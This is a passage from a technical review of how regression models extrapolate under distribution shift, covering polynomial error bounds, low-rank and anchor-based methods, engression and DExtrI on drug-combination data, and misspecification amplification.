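| Degree | Largest error at x = 2 if it is at most 1 on [0, 1] | (max dP/dQ)^(2d) | Exact τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7.46 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 127 |
| 3 | 99 | 64 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 577 | 256 | 76,000 |
| 5 | 3,363 | 1,024 | 2.1 million |

Most of the growth at degree 5 comes from the constant C_d, not from the density ratio. To guarantee a target error of 0.01, developers would need a source error below 0.000000005.

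This affects the average case too. When the labels are noisy and the sample is large, the average target error of ordinary least squares is the noise variance times the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the number of examples. That sum is 8 for straight lines and about 2.1 million for polynomials of degree 5. With a noise variance of 1, reaching an average target error of 0.01 takes about 800 examples for a straight line and about 210 million for a degree-5 polynomial.

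### Missing labels

The inequality also applies when the label determines whether an example enters the data, as when an instrument records a reading only if it falls within some range S. Statisticians call this truncated regression. It differs from covariate shift because, even at the same input, the recorded labels have a different distribution from the full set of labels.

Kalavasis and colleagues assume that each label is f*(x) plus normal noise with variance 1, and that at every input the label falls in S with probability at least α. They prove that the raw squared error over all labels is at most C/α² times the raw squared error over the recorded ones, where C is a constant. At a fixed input, (y − f(x))² is a degree-2 polynomial in the label y, and y has a normal distribution, which is log-concave. Neither f nor f* has to be a polynomial in x, so the result also covers neural networks.

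However, the bound is on the raw error, which never reaches zero. Suppose the true value is 0 at every input and the instrument records only positive readings. The best prediction for the recorded readings is their mean, 0.80. Its raw error is 0.36 on those readings and 1.64 on all readings, recorded or not, and more data of the same kind would not help. More elaborate methods that use knowledge of S can remove this bias, and the simple estimate is a reasonable starting point for them.

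The guarantee also applies to a simplified transformer layer that is given examples of an unknown linear function and predicts the function's next value. The squared error is a polynomial of degree 10 in the numbers in the prompt and the coefficients of the function. The guarantee therefore covers changes in either, but it involves a high power of the density ratio.

In *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to causal inference, in cases where treated and untreated people have no characteristics in common. Suppose a college gives a scholarship to every applicant above a certain test score and to no one else. Recipients and non-recipients never have the same score, so researchers usually estimate the scholarship's effect only near the cut-off. If the expected outcomes with and without the scholarship are both polynomials in the score,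 unlimited data determine both curves at every score, and therefore the average effect for all applicants. Cai and colleagues report that earlier results for the whole population assumed straight lines.

With limited data, the polynomial's degree matters. One guarantee, for densities that are the exponential of a polynomial of degree k, includes a factor of c^(−(k+1)), where c is the share of the range that the data cover. If the data cover half the range, the factor is 4 for degree 1 and 64 for degree 5. The required sample size grows with the square of this factor.

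*Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024) uses the Carbery–Wright inequality when the analyst doesn't know which values are missing. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026) combines several differently weighted estimates of a treatment effect to extrapolate where overlap is poor.

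### Features with only two values

Low degree alone does not guarantee a finite τ when features take only two values. Suppose each feature is −1 or 1 and the target distribution Q is uniform over all combinations. If x₁ is always −1 in training and the other features are uniform, max dP/dQ is 2. The error h = x₁ + 1 has degree 1, but it is 0 on every training input and 2 on the half of target inputs where x₁ = 1. The source error is therefore 0 and the target error is 2, so τ is infinite.

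The argument fails at the step that uses the Carbery–Wright inequality. If x₁ were spread evenly over [−1, 1], x₁ + 1 would be close to zero for only a small share of inputs, but when x₁ takes only two values, x₁ + 1 is exactly zero for half of the inputs.

Kalavasis and colleagues get a bound by limiting the influence of each feature on the error. The influence of x₁ is the average variance in h that comes from changing x₁ while the other features stay fixed. Scale h so that its total variance is 1, and suppose it is a(x₁ + 1) plus a weighted sum of the other features. The influence I of x₁ is then a². The source error is 1 − I, because a(x₁ + 1) is zero in training, and the target error is 1 + I. From source to target, the error grows by only 2% when I = 0.01 and triples when I = 0.5. When I = 1, the source error is 0 and the target error is 2, so their ratio is unbounded.

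Their theorem covers any degree d and any training set that contains a share s of the combinations. If no feature has an influence above I, and s is at least c · d · I^(1/(8d)) for some constant c, then the target error is at most a constant times s^(−2d) times the source error. The proof uses the invariance principle, by which a low-degree polynomial without influential features has nearly the same distribution when normal variables replace the two-valued ones, so the Carbery–Wright inequality applies approximately.

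The condition would be severe even if c were 1. A training set with half of the combinations would then require every influence to be at most 1/256 for degree 1, and at most about 1 in 4 billion for degree 2. Since the influences add up to at least 1, degree 2 would require over 4 billion features. If a feature never changes in training, developers also can't check the condition from source data.

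### Which polynomial training finds

If x₁ is always 1 in training, adding (1 − x₁) times any function to a perfect fit gives another perfect fit. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, ask which of these fits a neural network learns. They assume the network was trained on every combination in the training range and fits them all exactly, so any error comes from the combinations left out.

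For several simple kinds of network, they prove that gradient-based training approaches the minimum-degree interpolator. Of all the functions that fit the training data perfectly, this is the one with the least weight on the highest-degree terms, then on the next highest, and so on. In their experiments, transformers tended to do the same, though other architectures or very large learning rates could weaken this tendency.

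This preference can lead to errors as large as the function itself. In one of their examples, the true function is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, and x₁ = 1 throughout training. The minimum-degree fit is x₂ + x₃x₄. When x₁ is −1, the true function is the negative of this fit, so every nonzero prediction has the wrong sign.

In another example, the true function is the majority vote of three people, and the first two never both vote −1 in training. The minimum-degree fit is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2. If the first two people both vote −1 and the third votes 1, the fit gives 1, but the majority is −1.

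Kalavasis and colleagues apply their theorem to one of these networks, which computes a linear function whose coefficients are each a product of several weights. Early in training, the theorem's conditions hold, and the target error is at most a constant times the source error. The conditions fail later, but further training can still be worthwhile because the target error can fall even as its ratio to the source error rises. Suppose the true function is the sum of 1,000 features, one of which is always 1 in training. A model that predicts 0 has an error of 1,000 on both distributions, so the ratio is 1. A fully trained model replaces the fixed feature with a constant, which gives a source error of 0 and a target error of 2, so the ratio is infinite.

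The theory for transformers is still incomplete. Lintilhac (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, notes that the evidence for a minimum-degree preference was limited to experiments and much simpler architectures. The paper proves that transformers can generalize well on low-degree functions, but the proof assumes an idealised learner that favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change.

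In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) changed the preference by building knowledge of the task into the architecture. One task was to learn the product x₁x₂ with one of the four combinations missing. If the missing one is (−1, −1), the minimum-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1, the same additive rule that predicted warm wet days from the other three kinds. At the missing point it gives −3, while the true answer is 1.

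An ordinary transformer was right on 100% of the seen inputs and 0% of the unseen ones. Adding a mask that steers which inputs the model combines raised accuracy on the unseen inputs to 100%. Setting the initial weights to produce the same pattern left that accuracy at 0%, because training erased the pattern. Ma and colleagues designed the masks by hand for each task, so the masks supplied information that the training data lacked.

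### A polynomial against a neural network

Kalavasis and colleagues also compared a polynomial of degree 20 with a neural network of six layers and 110 ReLU neurons. The true function was sin(2πx) · sin(2πy), and the training inputs were uniform on a rectangle with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1. Both models fitted the function well on this rectangle. In plots over the square from −5 to 5 in each direction, the polynomial continues the pattern for some distance outside the rectangle, but the network does not. A second function gave a similar result.

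Their explanation is that a polynomial can approximate a smooth function closely on a bounded region, so the inequality applies approximately. But the bound is far too large to guarantee this result. The rectangle covers 2% of the square, so max dP/dQ is 50, and at degree 20 the bound includes a factor of 50⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁸. The polynomial also couldn't have been accurate over the whole square, because the function goes through ten full periods in each direction, and even the best polynomial of degree 20 would account for less than a tenth of its variation. The polynomial was therefore accurate only near the training data, and the theorem doesn't determine how far from the data that accuracy should extend.

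The comparison is also only an illustration, and it uses smooth functions, which suit polynomials. A piecewise-linear true function might well have favoured the network. The infinite τ for ReLU networks doesn't determine how a trained one behaves, and Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether the failure they saw comes from the structure of ReLU networks or from something else in the experiment.

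## Models with interactions between features

Low-degree polynomials allow interactions such as x₁x₂ but limit each feature's effect to a few simple curves. Additive models allow any curve for each feature but no interactions. Some models allow both arbitrary curves and certain kinds of interaction, and their accuracy can still carry over to combinations of feature values that never occur in training.

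### Filling in a table by multiplication

Suppose two features, x and y, take two values each, and the training data determine the expected label for three of the four combinations:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 1** | 2 | 4 |
| **x = 2** | 3 | ? |

An additive model predicts 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 for the missing entry. A multiplicative model, f(x, y) = u(x) · v(y), predicts 6, because going from x = 1 to x = 2 multiplies the label by 1.5, and 1.5 × 4 = 6. Both models fit the three known entries exactly, so the prediction depends on whether the modeller assumes that changing x adds a constant amount to the label or multiplies it by a constant factor.

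The multiplicative model is the simplest low-rank model. A model of rank r adds up r such products:

f(x, y) = u₁(x)v₁(y) + … + u_r(x)v_r(y).

The prediction is the inner product of a vector u(x) and a vector v(y). For example, if x is a viewer and y is a film, u(x) might contain the viewer's taste for comedy and taste for action, and v(y) the amount of each in the film. The predicted rating is then the taste for comedy times the amount of comedy, plus the taste for action times the amount of action. The functions u and v can have any shape, so a neural network can learn them.

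In a table of rank r, every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows. This is how the known entries can determine a missing one:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 1** | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **x = 2** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **x = 3** | 6 | 2 | ? |

The last row begins with 6 and 2, which is three times the start of the first row plus twice the start of the second. If the table has rank two, the missing entry is 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 18. This is a small example of matrix completion.

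The four entries at the top left determine the weights 3 and 2 only because neither of their rows is a multiple of the other. The smaller table has only one entry at the top left, the 2, so a rank-two model could put any number in its gap. Additive models are a special case of rank-two models, with vectors (f₁(x), 1) and (1, f₂(y)). A learner who allows rank two can therefore represent both answers, 5 and 6, but needs a larger table to decide between them.

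Allowing more interactions requires more data. In a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, one full row and one full column (199 entries) determine an additive model. If the table instead has rank three, three full rows and three full columns (591 entries) determine the other 9,409 entries, provided that the block where they cross also has rank three.

### Why the guarantee depends on the true function

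A bound on additive errors was enough for additive models because the difference between two additive functions is also additive. Multiplicative functions usually lack the corresponding property, and their errors can grow much faster. If the three known entries of the small table are equally likely in training, a small error can grow by a factor of about 46 at the missing entry, compared with at most 9 for an additive model.

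The error grows far more if the top-left entry is close to zero. If that entry were 0.2 instead of 2, the missing entry would be 4 × 3/0.2 = 60. A model that learned 0.3 instead of 0.2 would predict 40, so an error of 0.1 would become an error of 20. Since the entry can be arbitrarily close to zero, the restricted error ratio τ is infinite for the class of all multiplicative models. A useful guarantee needs an assumption about the true function that excludes such cases.

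Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, prove a guarantee of this kind. They divide the values of x into two groups and do the same for y, which splits the table into four blocks. The true function is an inner product of vectors f*(x) and g*(y), which may have infinitely many coordinates. There are three main conditions:

- **Coverage.** The source distribution covers every block except the bottom-right one, with a bounded density ratio on each. The target distribution may include all four blocks.
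- **No new directions.** For every direction in the vector space, the mean square of f*(x) along it is at most κ times as large in the second group of x values as in the first. The same holds for g*(y).
- **Spectral decay.** The singular values of the top-left block, which measure how much each coordinate contributes there, fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+γ)) for some γ > 0, where i is the position in the ranking. (There is also a version for exponential decay.)

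To see why new directions are a problem, suppose the true function is 1 in the three covered blocks and 2 in the fourth. The vectors are (1, 0) for the first group of each feature and (1, 1) for the second, so the second coordinate contributes nothing in training. A model that predicts 1 everywhere has no source error, but its squared error in the fourth block is 1.

The opposite mistake is possible even when all the conditions hold. If the true function is 1 everywhere, a rank-two model can fit the source perfectly and predict 2 in the fourth block. The method therefore has to find a suitable rank as well as fit the training data.

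The spectral condition is weaker than it may look. Much of matrix completion theory assumes that the known entries are scattered at random. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, earlier results for systematically missing entries required the matrix to have either exactly low rank or a sharp drop between consecutive singular values. In real data tables, the singular values usually decline gradually, with no obvious cutoff.

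They first analyse the simplest method, which is to choose a rank r and fit the model by least squares. Their bound includes a term proportional to r^(6−2γ) for the coordinates that the model leaves out. This term shrinks as r increases only if γ is above 3, and for γ = 1 it grows as r⁴. The result also requires the learned vectors to make enough use of all r coordinates, which least squares doesn't ensure.

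Their second method gets around both problems:

1. Fit a model with many more coordinates than seem necessary.
2. Use unlabelled inputs from the top-left block to measure how much each direction contributes there. Drop the weak ones, cutting where there is a clear relative gap between singular values.
3. Train a smaller model on the labelled source data, while keeping its predictions in the top-left block close to those of the reduced model.

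With high probability, the resulting target error is at most a constant times

ε² + C²(1 + 1/γ²) · r^(−2γ),

where C is the constant in the decay condition and r is the largest rank allowed. More data can make ε as small as desired, and the number of examples needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the size of the first model and the complexity of the functions it can use. The guarantee holds for every γ > 0 once r is large enough. For γ = 1, doubling r cuts the second term to a quarter. In the example where the true function is 1 everywhere, step 2 drops the unnecessary coordinate, because it contributes nothing in the top-left block.

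However, developers need to be able to sample independent pairs of x and y from that block. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold for other patterns of missing combinations.

### Turning new values into new combinations

Matrix completion seems to require that every value of each feature occur in training. Netanyahu and colleagues found a way to apply it to values outside the training range. They describe a new input as a training input, which they call the anchor, plus the difference between the two.

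Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the model has to predict at 1.5. It can use 0.8 as the anchor, with a difference of 0.7. The anchor occurs in training, and so does the difference, for example between 0.2 and 0.9. Only their combination is new. The model is an inner product of a vector for the difference and a vector for the anchor, so the problem is again to fill in a missing block:

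| | Difference 0 to 0.2 | Difference 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anchor 0 to 0.3** | inputs 0 to 0.5 (covered) | inputs 0.7 to 1 (covered) |
| **Anchor 0.8** | inputs 0.8 to 1 (covered) | input 1.5 (missing) |

If the true function is exponential, the table is multiplicative and f(1.5) = f(0.7) · f(0.8)/f(0), the same rule that gave 6 in the first example. If the true function is a straight line, the additive rule gives f(1.5) = f(0.7) + f(0.8) − f(0).

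During training, the method takes pairs of training inputs and learns to predict the label of one from the other and the difference between them. For a new input, it picks an anchor at random from the training inputs whose difference from the new input is close to one seen in training. If the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, no two differ by more than 1, so the method can't extrapolate beyond 2, and the covered blocks shrink to nothing as the input approaches that limit. In the paper's experiments, predictions were likewise accurate for about one width of the training range beyond its edge.

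Their theorem assumes that the true function has exactly the rank that the model uses and that its vectors use every coordinate in the top-left block. If the source error is small enough, the target error is then at most the source error times κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴). Here κ measures how well the source covers the three blocks, M is the largest true value, and σ² is a lower limit on the mean square of the true vectors along any direction. (The printed factor changes with the units of the output, while the actual growth doesn't, so it can't be correct on every scale.)

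Periodic functions suit this approach. For example, sin(a + d) = sin a · cos d + cos a · sin d, which has rank two in the anchor a and the difference d. The method extrapolated well on periodic functions, including one whose waves grew in height, but did much worse on a polynomial. A cubic has a rank of only four in this form, so high rank can't fully explain the difference. One possible reason is that some of its singular values are small, which makes errors grow quickly.

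Netanyahu and colleagues also tried the method on simulated robots. In the pushing task, the robot learned from demonstrations with goals on one side of a table and then had to push an object to goals on the other side. The table gives average errors outside the training range:

| Task | Anchors with inner product | Anchors with ordinary network | Best method without anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find where to grasp mugs, bottles and teapots | 0.018 | 0.112 | 0.118 |
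| Reach a goal | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Push an object to a goal | 0.020 | 0.159 | 0.199 |
| Strike a ball of unfamiliar mass | 0.149 | 0.495 | 0.274 |
| Move a ball with a robot hand | 0.147 | 0.409 | 0.331 |

Anchors alone helped little, and on three of the five tasks they did worse than the best method without anchors. The improvement came from combining anchors with the inner product. On the reaching task, a linear model did equally well.

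The method requires inputs that can be meaningfully subtracted. The raw shape measurements in the grasping task could not be, so the researchers first compressed each object's shape into a short list of numbers. They leave open which real problems have the required low-rank structure.

### Noise as a source of information

Another approach uses the random variation in the labels. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, introduce a method that learns the whole distribution of labels at each input, instead of only the average. They compare two ways in which noise η can enter a relationship between an input x and a label Y:

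- Y = g(x) + η, where the noise shifts the label after the function g has acted.
- Y = g(x + η), where the noise shifts the input before g acts.

Suppose the training inputs stop at x = 2 and the noise ranges from −1 to 1. In the model with noise outside g, no label depends on g beyond 2. With noise inside g, the highest labels at x = 2 are close to g(3) if g is increasing, so the training data contain information about g up to 3.

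The method has to match the whole distribution to use this information. It generates random predictions Ŷ and minimises

average of |Y − Ŷ| − ½ · average of |Ŷ − Ŷ′|,

where Ŷ′ is a second prediction for the same input. The first term rewards predictions close to the observed label, and the second rewards spread, so the predictions don't all collapse to the median. The loss is lowest when the predictions have the same distribution as the labels.

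Shen and Meinshausen prove that if g is strictly monotone and smooth, and the noise inside it has no upper or lower limit, then the distributions at the training inputs determine the distribution at every input. If the noise is outside g instead and the other conditions stay the same, two models can agree on all training inputs and differ by any amount elsewhere.

An experiment with two air pollutants illustrates the difference between engression and ordinary neural networks. Both were trained on the lowest quarter of readings for one pollutant to predict the other. Beyond that range, the ordinary networks' predictions varied widely between training runs. Engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance and then began to diverge moderately.

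### From one change at a time to combinations

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, August 2026) extends this idea to interactions. Its method, DExtrI, learns from data in which only one feature at a time differs from its baseline, as when researchers test each drug separately. It then predicts what happens when several features change together.

Take two features between 0 and 1, with a baseline of 0, and suppose that the label is

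Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + η),

where η has a standard normal distribution. The median label is exp(x₁) when only x₁ changes and exp(x₂) when only x₂ does. The additive function exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) − 1 fits these medians perfectly, but at (1, 1) it gives 4.44, while the true median is e², or 7.39.

The other percentiles contain the missing information. At (0, 0), the 84th percentile, where η is about 1, is e. This equals the median at (0, 1), so raising x₂ by 1 has the same effect as raising the noise by 1. At (1, 0), the 84th percentile is e², about 7.39. If raising x₂ has the same effect as raising the noise when x₁ is 1, this is also the median at (1, 1), a combination that never occurred in training.

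The comparison works because the label always increases with the noise, so the 84th percentile of the labels corresponds to the 84th percentile of the noise. If the label were η², noise values of −1 and 1 would give the same label, and the percentiles would no longer correspond.

The full model is

Y = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p) + g₁(β₁·x + h₁(ε)) + … + g_K(β_K·x + h_K(ε)).

The functions f are additive terms. Each g is an interaction that depends on a weighted sum of features, called an index, plus a function h of a shared noise variable ε. The additive terms contain no noise, so they shift all the percentiles at an input equally, and the gaps between percentiles depend only on the interactions.

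Šola and colleagues prove that if two models of this form give the same distribution of labels at every training input, they also agree on all combinations of values within the training ranges. The theorem's main assumptions are:

- The sum of the interaction terms is strictly increasing in the noise.
- Each h is strictly monotone and has no upper or lower limit.
- Each interaction involves at least two features, and no two interactions involve the same set.
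- Each g is a sum of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, but is not itself a polynomial.
- If there are several interactions, their noise terms grow at different rates.

The exclusion of polynomials is significant because it rules out a plain product such as x₁x₂, which comes from squaring x₁ + x₂.

The requirement that each interaction involve at least two features is also essential. The rival model Y = (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) − 1) · exp(η) gives the same distribution of labels as exp(x₁ + x₂ + η) when only one feature differs from 0, but at (1, 1) its median is 4.44 instead of 7.39. The theorem excludes the rival because multiplying it out gives terms such as exp(x₁ + η), in which noise acts on a single feature. So the noise helps only if the modeller also assumes something about where it enters the model.

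In practice, the noise must also be large enough. If its standard deviation in the example were 0.2 instead of 1, η would reach 1 only about once in 3.5 million observations. The theorem would still apply because it assumes the distributions are known exactly, but a realistic sample would contain almost no direct information about the value at (1, 1).

### Tests on drugs and neural-network settings

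Šola and colleagues tested DExtrI on two collections of experiments that measured how well cancer cells survive different drugs. They trained the models on single-drug measurements and tested them on combinations. The smaller collection, O'Neil, has 11,856 single-drug measurements of 38 drugs and 358,560 measurements of combinations. The larger, ALMANAC, has 101 drugs and over a million measurements of each kind. The table gives mean squared errors divided by the variance of the single-drug labels.

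| Model | O'Neil | ALMANAC |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.045 | 0.820 |
| Engression | 1.477 | 0.863 |
| Additive neural network | 1.675 | 0.731 |
| Linear regression | 1.759 | 0.869 |
| Ordinary neural network | 2.519 | 0.807 |

DExtrI's error was 38% lower than the additive network's on O'Neil but 12% higher on ALMANAC. So a model that allows interactions isn't always better at predicting drug combinations, even when the training data have the form it was designed for.

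They also used DExtrI to predict how five settings, including the learning rate and the number of layers, affect a small neural network's error rate. For each of eight classification tasks, the training data contained 39 distinct configurations, which changed one setting at a time from a baseline. The test data contained 5,000 configurations in which the settings varied together.

DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven of the eight tasks. It beat the next-best model by over 20% on three of them, but by only 0.1% on another. On the eighth task, engression's error was 1.83 and DExtrI's was 3.38. Šola and colleagues attribute this result to an unusually flat relationship between the settings and the error rate, which left little to gain from modeling interactions.

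In many datasets, the other features stay close to their baselines without matching them exactly. For six such datasets, the researchers trained on the examples in which at most one feature was far from its baseline and tested on the rest. DExtrI had the lowest average error for every dataset and training-set size they tried. For example, when they trained on a quarter of the data from a power plant, DExtrI's error was 0.52, compared with 2.35 for engression and 4.37 for the additive network.

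In simulations with 40 features, DExtrI again had the lowest error in all six settings, but its advantage over additive models was smaller, with a lead of 1% to 23% over the additive network. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05 for features that ranged from about 0 to 2, so the labels may have contained little information about the interactions. The simulated noise also affected single-feature terms, which the theorem doesn't allow.

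The networks in DExtrI don't enforce all of the theorem's assumptions either, so the theorem doesn't directly explain these results. Šola and colleagues leave open how much data the method needs and how well it works when the assumptions hold only approximately.

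## When the assumed structure is wrong

The guarantees for structured models assume that the true function has the same structure as the model, even on inputs that never occur in training. If the structure is only approximately right, a weaker guarantee still holds, but it depends on a number that can't be determined from source data.

### How misfit enters the bound

Dong and Ma measure the misfit of a model class F by ε_F. This is the average squared gap between the true function f* and the closest function in F, with half of the inputs drawn from P and half from Q. Their Proposition 2.1 says that every f in F satisfies

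E_Q[h²] ≤ (8τ + 4) · ε_F + 4τ · E_P[h²],

where τ is the restricted error ratio. To derive it, let g be the closest function in F. Its mean squared gaps from f* on P and on Q average to ε_F, so neither can exceed 2ε_F. The rest follows from the fact that (a + b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b²:

1. Since f − f* = (f − g) + (g − f*), the target error is at most 2E_Q[(f − g)²] + 4ε_F.
2. Both f and g belong to F, so E_Q[(f − g)²] ≤ τ · E_P[(f − g)²].
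3. On the source, E_P[(f − g)²] ≤ 2E_P[h²] + 4ε_F.

Substituting the third line into the second and the second into the first gives the proposition.

Enlarging F lowers ε_F but can raise τ. In the earlier example, cold dry, warm dry and cold wet days are equally common in training and have a 5%, 10% and 15% chance of lightning respectively, while all target days are warm and wet. The additive model predicted a 20% chance for the target days, but here we assume the true chance is 40%. The table compares four model classes after least-squares training with unlimited data.

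| Model class | τ | ε_F | Source error | Limit from Proposition 2.1 | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1 | 0.023 | 0.0017 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Functions of temperature | 3 | 0.012 | 0.0017 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Additive functions | 9 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| All functions | infinite | 0 | 0 | none | anything up to 0.36 |

The additive class does best here, even though its τ is nine times that of the constants. Its limit is still almost four times the actual error, but only because the proof bounds the square of a sum loosely. Adding root-mean-square errors instead makes the limit exact. The closest additive function is off by 0.02 on warm wet days and by 0.06 on the others, and 0.02 + √9 × 0.06 = 0.2, the actual gap between 20% and 40%.

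### An interaction that leaves no trace in the source data

We can fill in the third column of that table only because the example specifies the true chance on warm wet days. In a simpler case, lightning needs both warmth and moisture, so its true chance is 0 on the three kinds of day in the training data and M on warm wet days. An additive model fits the training data perfectly and predicts 0 for warm wet days, so its source error is 0 and its target error is M². The western records are the same whether M is 0 or 1, however many years they cover.

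An additive function can match any three values in a 2×2 table, so three values cannot show that the truth is not additive. Larger tables allow some tests. If each feature has ten values and the source covers 60 of the 100 combinations, connected in a single graph, an additive model has 19 free parameters, which leaves 41 independent checks. Failing any of them would show that the truth is not additive. But a function can pass all 41 and still take any values on the other 40 combinations.

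The same is true of the other model classes, including the multiplicative models that fit the same three cells as additive models but predict a different value for the fourth. Source data can show that a structural assumption is wrong, but they can confirm it only for the inputs they contain.

### Small misfits that training makes larger

Even if a class contains a function that is close to the truth everywhere, the results can be poor, because training may choose a different function. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call this misspecification amplification. They assume that some function g in F is within a distance u of the true function at every input, so the target error of g is at most u² for any target distribution. They prove that least squares can still have a target error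 close to C · u², where C is the largest density ratio, even with unlimited training data.

Their example has only two functions to choose from. Training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and every label is a fair coin flip, so the true function is 0.5 everywhere. In deployment, all inputs come from the first 1/C of the range. With C = 100 and u = 0.05, the two functions could be:

| | Prediction on [0, 0.01] | Prediction elsewhere | Source error | Target error |
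|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good function g | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Bad function | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.0024 | 0.24 |

Least squares picks the bad function, which has slightly lower source error. More data only makes this choice more certain. The ratio bound is correct here, since 100 × 0.0024 is 0.24, but the class contains a function that is about a hundred times better on the target.

Some obvious remedies don't work. If the learner may also average the two functions, the mixture with the lowest source error weights them about equally, and its target error is still about 30 times that of g. Since g is close to the truth everywhere, the learner could instead minimise the largest gap between prediction and label, but with noisy labels this can favour the wrong function even without any shift. Suppose the only input has label 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The correct prediction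 of 0.25 has a largest gap of 0.75, while a prediction of 0.5 has a largest gap of only 0.5.

Importance weighting would choose g, because it compares the functions by their error on the target. But it requires information about Q that Amortila and colleagues assume the learner doesn't have, and it can be unstable when C is large. *TILT* (2026) tested weighting by the exact density ratio with a deliberately misspecified model class and 1,024 labelled source examples. Weighted and unweighted training performed about equally well without a shift, but weighted training got rapidly worse as the shift grew. A method with a penalty computed on unlabelled target inputs was more stable. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) also found that full weighting did poorly under a stronger shift in simulations with misspecified models. Unweighted least squares remained competitive when the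 sample was small and the labels were noisy.

### A training method that avoids amplification

Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which needs no information about Q. It compares every pair of functions in the class, but only on the training inputs where their predictions differ by at least 3u. It then chooses the function that does best in its least favourable comparison. In the example, the two functions differ by 0.44 on the first 1% of the range and by 0.05 on the rest. The cut-off 3u is 0.15, so only the first 1% counts, and g wins easily.

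This works because g is never more than u from the truth. Where another function differs from g by 3u or more, it is at least 2u from the truth, so g is more accurate at every input in the comparison. With enough data, any function that often differs from g by this much loses the comparison to g. The chosen function is therefore within 3u of g, and so within 4u of the truth, at almost every training input. Its squared error at those inputs is at most 16u², even if some of them become more common.

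The full guarantee is that, with high probability,

E_Q[h²] ≤ 17u² + (a constant) · C · log|F| / n,

where |F| is the number of functions in the class and n is the number of training examples. C multiplies only the second term, which disappears as the data grow. In the example, the first term is 0.0425, compared with an error of 0.24 for least squares. A variant lowers 17 to 10, but its second term shrinks only as 1/√n. Nobody knows the best possible factor.

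For now, the method is mainly of theoretical interest. It doesn't appear to be computationally tractable, because the cut-off makes the objective discontinuous. The proof covers only finite classes, although Amortila and colleagues expect that it can be extended. Developers don't need to know u in advance, since another version chooses the cut-off from the data. But some function in the class must be close to the truth everywhere. If the closest function is good only on average under the source, F might contain only the bad function, and no method that has to choose from F could avoid the amplification.

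### Amplification when the density ratio is infinite

The remedy also requires a finite C. If C is infinite and only τ is finite, some amplification may be unavoidable. Suppose F is closed under addition and scaling, as additive models are, and training uses least squares with unlimited data. The fitted function is then the projection of f* onto F, and its root-mean-square distance from g under P is at most u. This distance can grow by a factor of √τ on the target, and g itself is up to u from the truth, so

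E_Q[h²] ≤ (1 + √τ)² · u².

In the example with true values 0, 0, 0 and M, the best additive function is wrong by M/4 on each kind of day. So u is M/4, τ is 9, and the limit is 16u², or M², which is exactly the additive model's error. If the labels can be negative, no other method can guarantee less, because a true value of −M on the fourth kind of day would produce the same source data and the same u, and any single prediction is wrong by at least M in one of the two cases.

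Amortila and colleagues describe a similar division in reinforcement learning. Their method avoids amplification if the ordinary density ratio between a policy's situations and the logged ones is bounded. Earlier work had shown that amplification is unavoidable if only a ratio of errors within the model class is bounded. For linear models, that ratio compares second-moment matrices as τ does. A finite τ is therefore a weaker condition than a finite C, but it protects less when the model is slightly wrong.

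### Experiments designed for the wrong model

Researchers can cause a covariate shift by choosing which experiments to run. In Bayesian optimal experiment design, an algorithm picks the inputs that should reveal the most about the model's parameters, and these may be very different from the inputs people later use the model on.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, tested the effect with a true function of 1 + 2x − 0.5x² and ten measurements per run. All the methods for choosing inputs gave similar errors when the model was a quadratic, however large the shift. When the model was a straight line, the standard adaptive method caused a larger shift than random selection and had a larger error.

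A calculation with the same function suggests why. The best places to measure a straight line on the range from −4 to 4 are the two ends. The true function equals −15 and 1 there, so the fitted line is −7 + 2x and its source error is 0. If the target inputs are spread evenly over the range, the target error is 34.1, while the best possible line has an error of 5.7. τ for straight lines is only 1 for this shift, so the error could not have grown if the true function were a straight line. Measuring only at the ends is ideal if the model is right, but it misses the middle of the range, where the true function is furthest from the fitted line.

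Tang and colleagues split the target error into the error of the best model in the class (here 5.7), the mean squared gap between the learned model and that best model (here 28.4), and a cross term. The cross term is positive when the gap and the best model's error tend to have the same sign, and negative when they tend to cancel. It is zero for straight lines, because the best line's errors are uncorrelated with every linear function, but it can matter for nonlinear models.

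In their other experiment, Tang and colleagues located sound sources from intensity measurements. At some stages, the method with less shift had the larger error. They guess that the cross term is the cause. They also changed the selection rule to favour inputs resembling those in the test distribution, which reduced the error of the misspecified models.

### Reporting a range instead of one prediction

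Developers who don't trust a structural assumption can make a weaker one and report every prediction consistent with it. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) choose an order q and assume that, even outside the training data, the true function's q-th derivative in each direction stays within the range it takes on the training inputs.

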